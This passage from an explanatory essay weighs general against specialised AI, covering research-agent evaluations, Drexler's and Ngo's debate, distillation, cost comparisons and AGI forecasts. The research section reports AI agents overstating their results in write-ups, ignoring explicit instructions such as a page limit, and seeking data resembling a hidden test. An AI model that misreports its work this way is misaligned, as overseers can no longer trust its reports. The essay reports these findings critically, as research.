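The trials have serious limits as evidence. Many new businesses run by people also lose money, few would be profitable after 77 hours, and no human managers started the same businesses for comparison. When a model forgets a policy, the harness may be more at fault than the model. But a small shop should be easier to run than a large company, and it produces sales figures every day. If general models can't yet reliably make money from one, their ability to generalise to business is still limited. Their losses aren't evidence for direct training,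 because no trial tested a system trained mainly on shopkeeping.

### Research with and without a fixed goal

Three studies from 2026 tested AI on different parts of AI research, and the results were worse when researchers left more decisions to the AI.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments when they already have a problem and a score. In each of eight tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, the tested model proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent wrote the code, so the tested model's programming skill had little effect on the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

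A model is twice as efficient as an expert if it reaches the same score with half the computing time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final results, regardless of computing used, had improved much more slowly.

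The researchers then withheld the scoring method on four tasks. The efficiency of two older Claude models fell by roughly half or more, but with so few tasks this could be chance. Without the scoring method, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

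Neither the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified nor the human submissions contained a genuinely new component, so this isn't evidence that the models were less inventive than the experts. It more likely means that people can do well on these tasks by combining and adjusting known methods. The test also doesn't cover choosing which problem to work on.

Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training models specifically to choose experiments, in which case the improvement could be a by-product of general progress. That would be good evidence for Ngo's view, since models would then have gained this skill mainly by generalising.

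Epoch AI's test had a clear goal but required a new method. Researchers gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of computing to invent a better way of training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The standard was a recent human invention, which neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

Adjusted for how much its method slowed training, GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement was at most 15% of the human method's. Fable 5's method didn't help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by luck more likely, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were.

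This was a demanding standard, because the human method was a published success and most research ideas never become one. Nobody gave human researchers the same budget to see how often they would match it. But newer models that probably knew the method from their training data also failed to match its full result, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the most open-ended work. It gave Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers, one on the personalities of language models and one on detecting when new data differs from a model's training data. For each question, Claude had six days and $3,000 worth of model use, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded Claude's papers as they would for a leading conference. They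 gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The AI agents did all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to broken computing systems. Their first ideas were sensible and resembled the researchers' own early approaches, but the agents rejected them after small, weak experiments and never started over. When automated reviewers criticised the papers, the agents mostly added caveats. They also ignored explicit instructions, such as the page limit, and spent less than half of their budget for using models.

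Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the main researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, a bias they discuss openly. But GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems when the researchers repeated one project with different software, so the failures don't seem specific to one model or harness, though stronger models have come out since.

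A smaller test supports the idea that judging what is worth doing is a separate difficulty. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among humans. The test has only 92 pairs, chosen because researchers felt strongly about them. Datasets of this kind are typically about that size, which is far too small for most training.

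### Could developers manufacture the practice?

The first argument against Ngo is that jobs with little training data now will have more later. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder describes how language models began by imitating text from the web, then moved on to practising on purpose-built tasks with automatic scoring. He expects robots to follow the same path. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, researchers similarly work directly on a new benchmark once they realise that it is within reach of current techniques. Developers could build thousands of simulated companies for AI to practise management in.

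Suppose a developer builds 10,000 simulated companies and has a model run each one 1,000 times. Even if each run contains only one decision, that gives 10 million decisions, 100 times as many as in the real records. But if every simulated company is built on the same wrong assumption about how customers react to higher prices, the model will learn that mistake. Only better information from real companies can correct it, because more runs of the same simulator would repeat the assumption.

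Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, raised a related worry in Patel's debate. According to 张, Millidge thinks AI might excel on every benchmark but still not spread through the real world because of a gap between simulation and reality.

Simulated companies could still teach useful habits, such as keeping track of cash or checking whether a supplier exists. This would fit Ngo's argument, because he proposed training AI in simulated worlds that need not resemble the final job. Mass-produced environments would be evidence against his argument only if they were realistic enough to teach the job itself. A model that practised in a crude simulation and then ran a real company well would be generalising.

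### Could records of human work replace trial and error?

People produce a lot of writing about their work, including emails, minutes, research papers and drafts. A developer could train a model to imitate this writing, or turn it into practice tasks that can be scored. For example, the developer could take the question from a published research paper, write a marking scheme based on what the researchers did, and reward a model for research plans that meet the scheme.

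Millidge offers some support for the idea that models can learn much of what they need from examples. In 张's summary, he estimates that training on large amounts of artificial worked reasoning already gets a model about 80% of the way to the level it finally reaches with reinforcement learning. But those examples are mostly from subjects where someone can check the answer, and a board's minutes don't show whether its decision was right.

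Human records also leave a lot out. Research papers rarely describe the months spent on abandoned ideas, although the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked the ability to judge when to abandon an idea. Some of what the records contain may mislead a machine. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents managed their time badly because they had learned from people, who can't reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

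Training on one company's records can also weaken the general abilities a model learned earlier. O'Neill said this loss begins after hundreds of small updates by imitation. Reinforcement learning preserves those abilities better because it changes the weights less, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. A model that has to keep learning about its company for years would need a training method that adds knowledge without this loss, or would have to keep what it learns in notes.

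### Could a hard job be split into easier ones?

A job that is data-poor as a whole may consist largely of data-rich tasks. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that AI research consists substantially of work such as optimising software and testing experiments, much of which amounts to software engineering. Drexler's picture of many specialised services working together depends on a similar division of work into tasks.

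There is good evidence that dividing the work helps. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, estimated in a November report that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). TasteVal also shows that the division can go further than engineering, since AI can be trained to choose experiments, which looks like a matter of judgement, once there is a score.

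Work that AI doesn't speed up can still limit how fast a whole project goes. If AI makes half of a 100-day research project a hundred times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the project takes 50.5 days, so it is only about twice as fast. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, use this reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to argue that progress might stay slow if some bottlenecks are hard to remove. They expect rapid progress where results are easy to verify, such as making AI systems more efficient. METR, however, has so far found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

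Splitting a job into tasks works best when the tasks are fairly independent. The research agents could do nearly all of the individual tasks, but they failed at decisions that affected the whole project, such as which criticism mattered most and when to start again. Chief executives constantly make decisions like these. Software can forecast sales and draft job adverts, but whether to spend the money on a new factory or a new design team depends on what the company is trying to become. No large set of scored examples exists for that choice, so an AI system that makes it well will probably have learned to do so from other work.

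## Why might both approaches be needed?

A company could use a general model to help with its strategy and specialised software to forecast its sales. This seems sensible, but some people think that enough specialised systems working together could do everything, while others expect a single general model to become so good that nobody will need specialised ones.

### A world of specialised services

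Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes in detail how specialised systems could be enough. In this model, called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document, with limited resources. General intelligence is a property of the whole collection, which includes services that develop new services, so no single agent has to be able to do everything.

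"Bounded" describes the service's task, but the system's knowledge can be broad. Drexler thought that deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering could improve a translation service, and that the service would still only translate. A service could therefore come from either of Ngo's approaches, although Drexler mostly pictured fairly narrow components.

Drexler explained how services could cover every task by imagining a space in which similar tasks are close together. Each service covers part of the space, like a tile on a floor. Software could represent each task and service as a vector, a list of numbers, and send each task to the service with the most similar vector.

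Suppose the vectors have two numbers, one for translation and one for legal work. A request to check a Finnish contract is (0.6, 0.8), a translation service is (1, 0), and a contract-checking service is (0.28, 0.96). To measure similarity, the software multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The translation service scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, and the contract-checking service scores 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.96 ≈ 0.94, so the software sends the request to the contract-checking service. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers.

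If no existing service is close enough, a slower service adapts an existing system or trains a new one. If that fails too, automated AI research looks for new designs, training methods and data. The collection of services can keep broadening this way even if no individual service generalises well. Drexler considered such a collection general AI in its own right. He also thought it would be easier to control than a single agent that keeps modifying itself, because developers can test a stable service thoroughly before releasing it.

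### Ngo's objections

Ngo replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after several conversations with Drexler. He was sympathetic to the idea that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything better than a human. But he doubted that a collection of services could compete with unified systems in the long run.

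One reason was that many complex tasks are hard to divide into separate parts. Ngo's example was writing his reply to Drexler, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, update it as he wrote, and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. The Finnish contract raises the same problem. If a word could mean either "deliver" or "transfer ownership", the translation service must account for the legal importance of the difference, and the contract-checking service must account for the ambiguity in the original.

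Ngo objected to people deciding what each part of a system should do, because systems that learned their own organisation were already beating ones organised by hand. He had no objection to the parts themselves, and many of today's large models have them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses only 49 billion of them for each word or piece of a word. Each layer has 384 small networks, called experts, and normally uses six at a time. Drexler cited an earlier network of this type as evidence that even a single system will divide work among its parts. But the experts in that network specialised during training, without anyone assigning them subjects, which fits Ngo's view at least as well.

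Ngo also pointed out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If services for translation, contracts and complaints all have to understand text well, building that ability separately for each one is wasteful. A single system that picks up new tasks quickly would be even more efficient, but Ngo thought such a system would be an AGI and no longer a service.

Something also has to coordinate the services by choosing which ones to use, passing work between them and noticing when the result makes no sense. Ngo argued that doing this well on new tasks requires a broad understanding of the world. He guessed that Drexler would break the coordinator into bounded services too. They would then disagree only about whether a coordinator built that way could keep up with a unified one.

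### Drexler's update

Drexler published his report shortly before GPT-2 came out. In it, he found it hard to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. A language model can now use the same weights to translate documents, check contracts and answer complaints.

In his 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler admits that he had no idea how strong and general language models could become, but he thinks the broader picture is still right. In his updated version, large models interpret requests, keep track of the context and direct smaller specialists, so the general model itself has a specialised job. Drexler thus concedes much of Ngo's point about the coordinator. They still disagree about how much work the general model should hand over to the specialists.

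Drexler's argument for delegating a lot to smaller models is partly about computing. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. Developers get the best results by increasing both together, so the computing needed grows with the square of the model's size. The computing used to train one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train (500/50)² = 100 models with 50 billion, or 10,000 models with 5 billion. Those 10,000 models would have 50 trillion parameters in total, 100 times as many as the single large model.

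However, this overstates how much more knowledge the small models would contain. They would all have to learn to read, so many of their parameters would store the same things 10,000 times over. Developers can avoid some of this repeated learning by fine-tuning copies of an existing model, as Drexler notes, but then much of the specialists' ability comes from a generalist. Drexler also accepts that specialising takes expert knowledge and well-chosen data, and that coordinating the specialists takes further work. He expects AI to make both easier.

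A later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, describes systems with several components as already dominant. This supports specialisation less than it seems to, because ten copies of one general model with different instructions are also a system with several components.

### Could one general model replace the specialists?

In programming contests, a general model has made specialised work unnecessary. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, OpenAI fine-tuned its general reasoning model o1 and added contest strategies designed by people. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares this system with o3, a newer general model. o3 developed its own strategies through reinforcement learning, without any designed by people, and reached record scores on programming benchmarks. This result shows that the hand-designed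 strategies were unnecessary, but o3 may still have needed practice at programming.

General models also did better in a test on wound photographs that were new to every model. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) reports scores of 72.5% for ChatGPT and 62.1% for Claude, both higher than the medical models' scores. The medical models were smaller, which could explain the gap. But neither version of Google's MedGemma beat the ordinary Gemma 3 model, so the medical training doesn't seem to have helped with this task.

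Small specialist models do much better when the task is narrow and never changes. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), small fine-tuned models rivalled the leading general models at identifying relationships in a text, such as one character being another's sister. The small models had been trained on the task, while the general models were given no examples. The comparison is fair for a user who would otherwise ask a chatbot, but it doesn't show how well a general model would do with a few examples in its instructions.

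Small models are often faster as well. The same paper estimates that a model with 360 million parameters takes about 0.12 seconds per answer on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. But companies may run their large models on much better hardware. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) compared models on extracting information from contracts. A small specialised model took 131 seconds per document, less than GPT-5.4 (194) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (351), but more than Claude Opus 4.6 and the Gemini models (about 93 to 100).

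Speed is especially important for routing, the job of deciding which model should handle each request. *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (2026) set a target of at least 85% accuracy, with 95% of decisions taking no more than two seconds. No model met it. DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, was right 83% of the time but too slow. The best small model was right 79% of the time and typically took about one second. Newer models would probably do better, but routing is a problem for any collection of services, because the quality of the services matters less if a fifth of requests go to the wrong one.

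### When a small model pays for itself

*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on only about 220 examples to check transcripts, for instance for whether an agent had made a disclosure. The chip that runs the model costs $134 a day, however many transcripts it checks.

At 10,000 transcripts a day, the small model saves $3,480 a month compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chip costs $4,020 over 30 days, so GPT-4o would cost $7,500, or 2.5 cents per transcript. The small model becomes cheaper at 134/0.025 = 5,360 transcripts a day:

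| Transcripts a day | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2.50 | $134 |
| 1,000 | $25 | $134 |
| 5,360 | $134 | $134 |
| 10,000 | $250 | $134 |

A shoe shop with 100 emails a day should clearly use the large model. Even a busier company has to recover the cost of preparing the small model. Suppose it spends $20,000 on collecting examples, training and testing. At 10,000 transcripts a day, it saves $116 a day and recovers the money in about six months. At 6,000 a day, it saves only $16 a day and takes almost three and a half years to recover the money, by which time both models will probably be obsolete.

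The result also depends heavily on the large model's price, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) puts the cost of a medical diagnosis at 1.28 cents with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.10 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If checking a transcript also cost 1.28 cents, the small model would be cheaper only above about 10,500 transcripts a day. If the chip could handle no more than 10,000 a day, the small model would cost at least 1.34 cents per transcript, so the large model would be cheaper at any volume. The small model can be cheaper only if the large model's price per task is higher than the chip's daily cost divided by the number of tasks it can do in a day.

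The DeepLens paper proposes a diagnosis system that uses a small model and costs 0.72 cents per case. For 10,000 cases a year, this saves $56 compared with Gemini and $38 compared with Claude, and neither amount would pay for an hour of a specialist engineer's time. A hospital might still prefer a small model because the model can run on the hospital's own computers, so patients' data can stay there.

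Mistakes can easily cost more than the computing. On one of its criteria, the transcript model marked all 53 test cases "pass" and was right 90.6% of the time, the same score as a program that always answers "pass". At that rate, it would miss about 940 failures in 10,000 transcripts a day. If a large model would catch them all, the $116 saved by not using it would be worthwhile only if catching each failure was worth less than about 12 cents.

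### Broad training, then training on chosen tasks

Developers who want a specialist usually fine-tune a pre-trained general model on worked solutions to one kind of problem, and often add reinforcement learning. They may also build a harness that lets the model make many attempts.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, did this with two of NVIDIA's general models. They collected 22,000 contest problems and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model, write 1.2 million worked solutions for the smaller one to learn from. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,847 of the problems, rewarding only programs that earned full marks. The table gives scores on the 2025 IOI problems, which they had kept out of the training, with one attempt at each:

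| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano, general | 30 billion | 21.7% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 30 billion | 46.7% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning as well | 30 billion | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, general | 550 billion | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, general | 284 billion | 55.3% |

The specialised model beat a general model from the same family that was 18 times as large, but it didn't match the general model it had learned from. Most of the improvement came from the solutions of the model it had learned from. When the researchers left out these solutions and used only reinforcement learning, the score rose to just 24.9%.

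For the 2026 contest, the researchers fine-tuned the larger model on solutions from GLM-5.2, an even better general model. They also built a harness that ran for five rounds. In each of the first four rounds, the model wrote 200 programs per problem, the harness submitted ten varied ones, and the model used their scores to improve its next attempts. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000. The system scored 535.4 out of 600 in an unofficial run during the contest, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The system had the same time and submission limits as the contestants, but used up to 760 high-end chips.

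This is an impressive result for the combined approach, but it doesn't separate the effect of the specialised training from the effect of the harness. On the 2025 problems, a similar harness had raised the score of an earlier version of the specialised model from 304 points to 502. A general model such as GLM-5.2 might gain just as much from the harness.

The chemistry model ether0 also had a smaller advantage on some questions than on others. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) reports that ether0, which has 24 billion parameters, significantly outperformed leading general models, human experts and older specialised models, particularly on questions without multiple-choice answers. Another team tested models on 75 multiple-choice problems from the same dataset and reported in *From Knowledge to Action* (2026) that ether0 solved 25, the general model DeepSeek-R1 24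 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12. Ether0's developers warn that it may do poorly outside its training, for example on inorganic crystals, because it learned mainly from organic molecules.

### A general agent with specialised tools

A general model can also use an unmodified specialist model as a tool. Suppose a biologist asks which of five mutations is most likely to stop a drug from binding to a protein. A general agent reads the relevant papers and writes out each mutated protein's amino acid sequence. It sends the sequences to AlphaFold, which returns five predicted shapes with confidence scores. The agent then passes the shapes to a program that estimates how well the drug binds to each one. It compares these estimates with the papers and recommends a laboratory test.

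The agent can rely on AlphaFold to predict protein shapes, even though AlphaFold doesn't understand the question. But the agent does need to recognise when a tool is unreliable, as AlphaFold is for proteins without a fixed shape. Ngo thought a coordinator would need this broad understanding. Drexler's example of such a system is Stanford's Biomni, which gives a language model access to 150 specialised biomedical tools and 59 databases.

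*Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests HetMedAgent, a medical system that combines general language models with models specialised for particular types of medical data. The system weighs the evidence when the models disagree and requests a clinician's input when the result is too uncertain. On three real clinical decision tasks, the combination did significantly better than either kind of model alone. This suggests that the specialised models contributed something the general models lacked, although combining the outputs of several models may improve results even if none of them is specialised.

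Adding components to an AI system doesn't always help much. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinical agent systems were only modestly more accurate than plain language models. In some settings, the agent systems used more than ten times as much text and took more than twice as long. An extra component is most likely to be worth adding when it can do something the general model can't, such as predict a protein's shape.

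### Specialists and generalists that teach each other

Developers can also use specialists to improve a general model. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with checkable answers the standard way to make a model reason well in one subject. Applying it separately to copies of one model produces several specialists. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), researchers made five specialists this way, for tasks such as reading charts and finding buttons on a screen. Each was the best of the five in its own area and fell behind in the others, so a developer who wants one model that is good in all five areas has to combine the specialists' skills.

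DeepSeek did this for DeepSeek-V4. It trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then used more than ten of them to teach a single student model. The student writes its own answer to a problem. At each step, the training program compares the probabilities that the student and the relevant specialist give to every possible next word, and adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's. The quantity it tries to reduce is:

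L = Σ wᵢ × D(student ‖ specialist i)

Here wᵢ is the weight given to specialist i, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose only two next words are possible. The specialist gives them 90% and 10%, while the student gives them 50% each. D is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. If training moves the student to 80% and 20%, D falls to 0.04. Because the student learns from its own answers, the specialist can correct the mistakes the student actually makes.

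This method replaced a stage in which DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to train one model on all the subjects at once. DeepSeek says the new method largely avoids the loss of performance that such mixed training often causes. If so, developers can reduce interference between tasks by training on them separately, even if they want a single model at the end.

In Ficek and colleagues' tests, the largest DeepSeek-V4 model did better than both of the specialised NVIDIA models they had trained on DeepSeek's solutions. With one attempt at each problem, it scored 56.8% on the 2025 IOI, against 50.7% for the better of the two, and it also led on two other programming tests. A later version of the NVIDIA model, trained on GLM-5.2's solutions, scored higher on the IOI, at 59.4%. DeepSeek's model is also about three times as large as NVIDIA's, so its teacher models may explain only part of its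 lead.

Specialist and general models have been used to train each other. DeepSeek used specialists to train its general models, and NVIDIA then trained a new specialist on solutions generated by one of those general models.

### What "needed" could mean

The claim that both approaches are needed could mean that nobody can reach general AI without both, but the evidence for this is weak. NVIDIA, DeepSeek, and Wang and colleagues all relied on a general model, which makes a purely specialised route look unpromising but doesn't rule it out. In principle, Drexler's research services could keep filling gaps until none were left. It is also unclear whether a general model needs heavy practice on chosen tasks or only benefits from it.

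A more modest claim is that the best performance requires both. This is convincing for protein shapes, where AlphaFold's developers had special data and built biology into the design. It is less convincing for medical questions, where comparisons of general and specialised systems conflict. A specialised system's lead can also be temporary, as OpenAI's contest system showed. Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues expect some specialised systems to stay ahead because any system has limited capacity. But a general model doesn't have to outperform AlphaFold if it can use AlphaFold as a tool.

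The claim that using both is cheaper has the clearest support, at least for simple tasks done in very large numbers. It would hold even if a general model could do every task, just as a calculator is a cheaper way to add up a shop's receipts than a mathematician. This gives companies a reason to keep building specialized models after AGI arrives, but it doesn't show that they need such models to build AGI. A general model might build them itself whenever the volume of work justified the cost, making it one of Drexler's services for developing services.

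## How does the spectrum change forecasts of general AI?

In 2023, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to outperform people at every task by 2047. They gave machines the same chance of being able to do every job by 2116, even though jobs consist of tasks.

Ngo's report gives no date for AGI, but the spectrum helps explain why forecasters' dates differ so much. They call different points on it general. They also disagree about how much the work of automating one task helps with automating the next, and about whether rapid progress in data-rich work is evidence about data-poor work. Some of the earliest dates depend on a possible shortcut, in which AI that is good mainly at AI research develops the more general systems.

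### Where forecasters draw the line

The spectrum has no natural endpoint, so anyone who forecasts AGI has to choose which point on it counts as AGI. Suppose AI could do 60% of all work tasks in 2026, and the share it couldn't do halved every two years. It would reach 80% in 2028, 90% in 2030, 99% in about 2037 and 99.9% in about 2043. Two forecasters who agreed on this trend would still give dates 15 years apart if one set the threshold at 80% and the other at 99.9%.

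In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" as the point at which the same is true of every occupation. For both questions, they asked respondents to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

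The gap of about 70 years between the two forecasts is strange, because doing every task would seem to include doing every job. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for it. Before asking about all jobs, they had asked about four particular ones, including surgeon, and had respondents think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Those questions may have brought to mind obstacles that people don't think of when they read "every task".

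Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence even depended on how the researchers phrased the question. When asked for the year in which its chance would reach 50%, respondents gave a date about 17 years away. That date was 34 years away when the researchers named the years and asked for the chance in each. The combined date of 2047 was also 13 years earlier than the result of the same survey a year before.

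AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in 2024. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The researchers were still far too cautious about mathematics. Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

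The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI more exactly. To qualify, a system must be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

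The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the experts gave an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly half of 80%, or 40%. Their conditional chance reached 75% in 2065, or about 60% overall, which would put an even overall chance somewhere in the late 2050s. These overall figures are only approximate because they combine medians.

The question is also about whether the panel will agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as whether it does. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises the wording of another of the panel's questions. It mentions an earlier survey by the Institute, on existential risk, in which different wording changed people's estimates by a factor of 750,000.

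Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, has two questions about general AI. For "weakly general" AI, a single system has to do four things:

- pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by talking to it
- get at least 90% on questions about what ambiguous pronouns refer to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers
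- explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The definition incorporates Ngo's distinction by limiting exam papers and hours of play, so a system can't qualify through heavy practice on those two tests.

The question about full general AI has harder tests in the four areas that Longterm Wiki lists. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, average 90% on exam questions in many subjects, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt.

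In late October 2026, the median dates on Metaculus were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. The middle half of the forecasts for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036. In June 2025, the median in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was February 2027, so the date moved seven months later during a period of very fast progress. One possible reason is that it is hard to show publicly that a system meets the criteria. Developers rarely publish what they trained on, and nobody may bother to test a system on an old Atari game under the required conditions.

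| What AI has to do | Who answered | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Four tests, including school mathematics and an Atari game | Metaculus, October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Four harder tests, including assembling a model car | Metaculus, October 2026 | November 2030 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, October 2023 | 2047 |
| 90% of the tasks in every non-physical job, better than most professionals | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
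| Every job, better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, October 2023 | 2116 |

Easier definitions of AGI mostly get earlier dates, but not always. Under the Institute's definition, AGI needs no physical skills, can fail at a tenth of the tasks and can cost more than people do. The AI researchers were asked about machines without any of those allowances, yet they gave an earlier date, even though they answered before most of the recent progress. Forecasts evidently also depend on who is asked and how the question is worded, so the gap between two dates isn't a good measure of how much harder one kind of AGI is than another.

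### How much of the cost tasks share

If every task needs its own system, automation can spread only as fast as developers pay for one task after another. In 2023, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett used an example to show how much this could change if developers built on a general model. If it cost $1 trillion to automate each task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving, companies would start with the most profitable tasks and take a long time to reach the rest. If it instead cost $999 billion to build a general system and another $1 billion to adapt it to each task, the economy would go very quickly from having almost nothing automated to having almost everything automated.

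Both cases fit one formula for the cost of automating n tasks:

C(n) = F × [s + n(1 − s)]

F is the cost of automating one task from scratch, and s is the fraction of that cost spent on work that also applies to every other task. Developers pay the shared part, Fs, once, and the rest, F(1 − s), for each task. The value of s is 0 in the purely task-based approach and 1 in the most extreme generalisation-based approach, where a system could do every new task without further work.

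Here is the formula for 100 tasks, with F at $1 trillion and an industry that spends $1 trillion a year:

| Shared fraction (s) | First task | Each further task | All 100 tasks | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $100 trillion | 100 years |
| 0.5 | $1 trillion | $500 billion | $50.5 trillion | 50.5 years |
| 0.999 | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1.099 trillion | 1 year and 5 weeks |

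The first task costs the same and takes the same time in every row, so people who had watched only that task couldn't tell whether the other 99 would take five weeks or 99 years. Sharing has to be nearly complete to make a large difference. Sharing half of the cost saves only about half of the money, and s has to be about 0.91 to save 90% on 100 tasks.

The shared fraction, s, depends on how much less practice the next task needs, however many models there are. Companies now sell one model for many uses, but that doesn't show that s is high, because the model may still have needed practice at each skill, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world.

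It probably also varies a lot between tasks. The model that checked transcripts needed only about 220 examples on top of its general training, so nearly all of its cost was shared. AlphaFold had to learn about proteins from protein data. For a data-poor job such as running a company, F(1 − s) may be impossible to express in money, because nobody can buy data on decisions whose effects haven't happened yet.

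Barnett expected the change to be gradual. He thought it would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computing to get from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate almost everything. If the computing used for the largest models grew tenfold every two years, that would take 10 to 20 years. In terms of the formula, developers spread the shared cost over a series of systems, each of which can already do some of the tasks.

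### Hanson's many small pieces

The economist Robin Hanson has long held nearly the opposite view, including in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He argues that most innovation comes from many small improvements, and only a small part from big insights. He thinks a capable mind depends on a large stock of separate tools and knowledge, which many teams build and trade with each other. If so, no single advance would make most tasks cheap to automate, and s would stay fairly low. Barnett presented his calculation as a challenge to this view, because a general model would be one very large "lump" of innovation.

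Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, examined whether AI suddenly becomes good at narrow sets of tasks (a "crashing wave") or improves gradually at most tasks together (a "rising tide"). They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from an American government database of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI's work from experienced workers. They found little evidence of crashing waves. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to over 70% in the summer of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect AI to do most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

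These results give each side some support. Progress was gradual, as Hanson would expect, but also broad, which is harder to explain if every task needs its own innovations. The study doesn't measure s, though. Developers could produce a rising tide by buying practice material for every subject each year, like the ten companies in the earlier example. The sample also includes only work that a language model can attempt in text, so progress on physical jobs and long projects could still come in separate waves.

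### Time horizons

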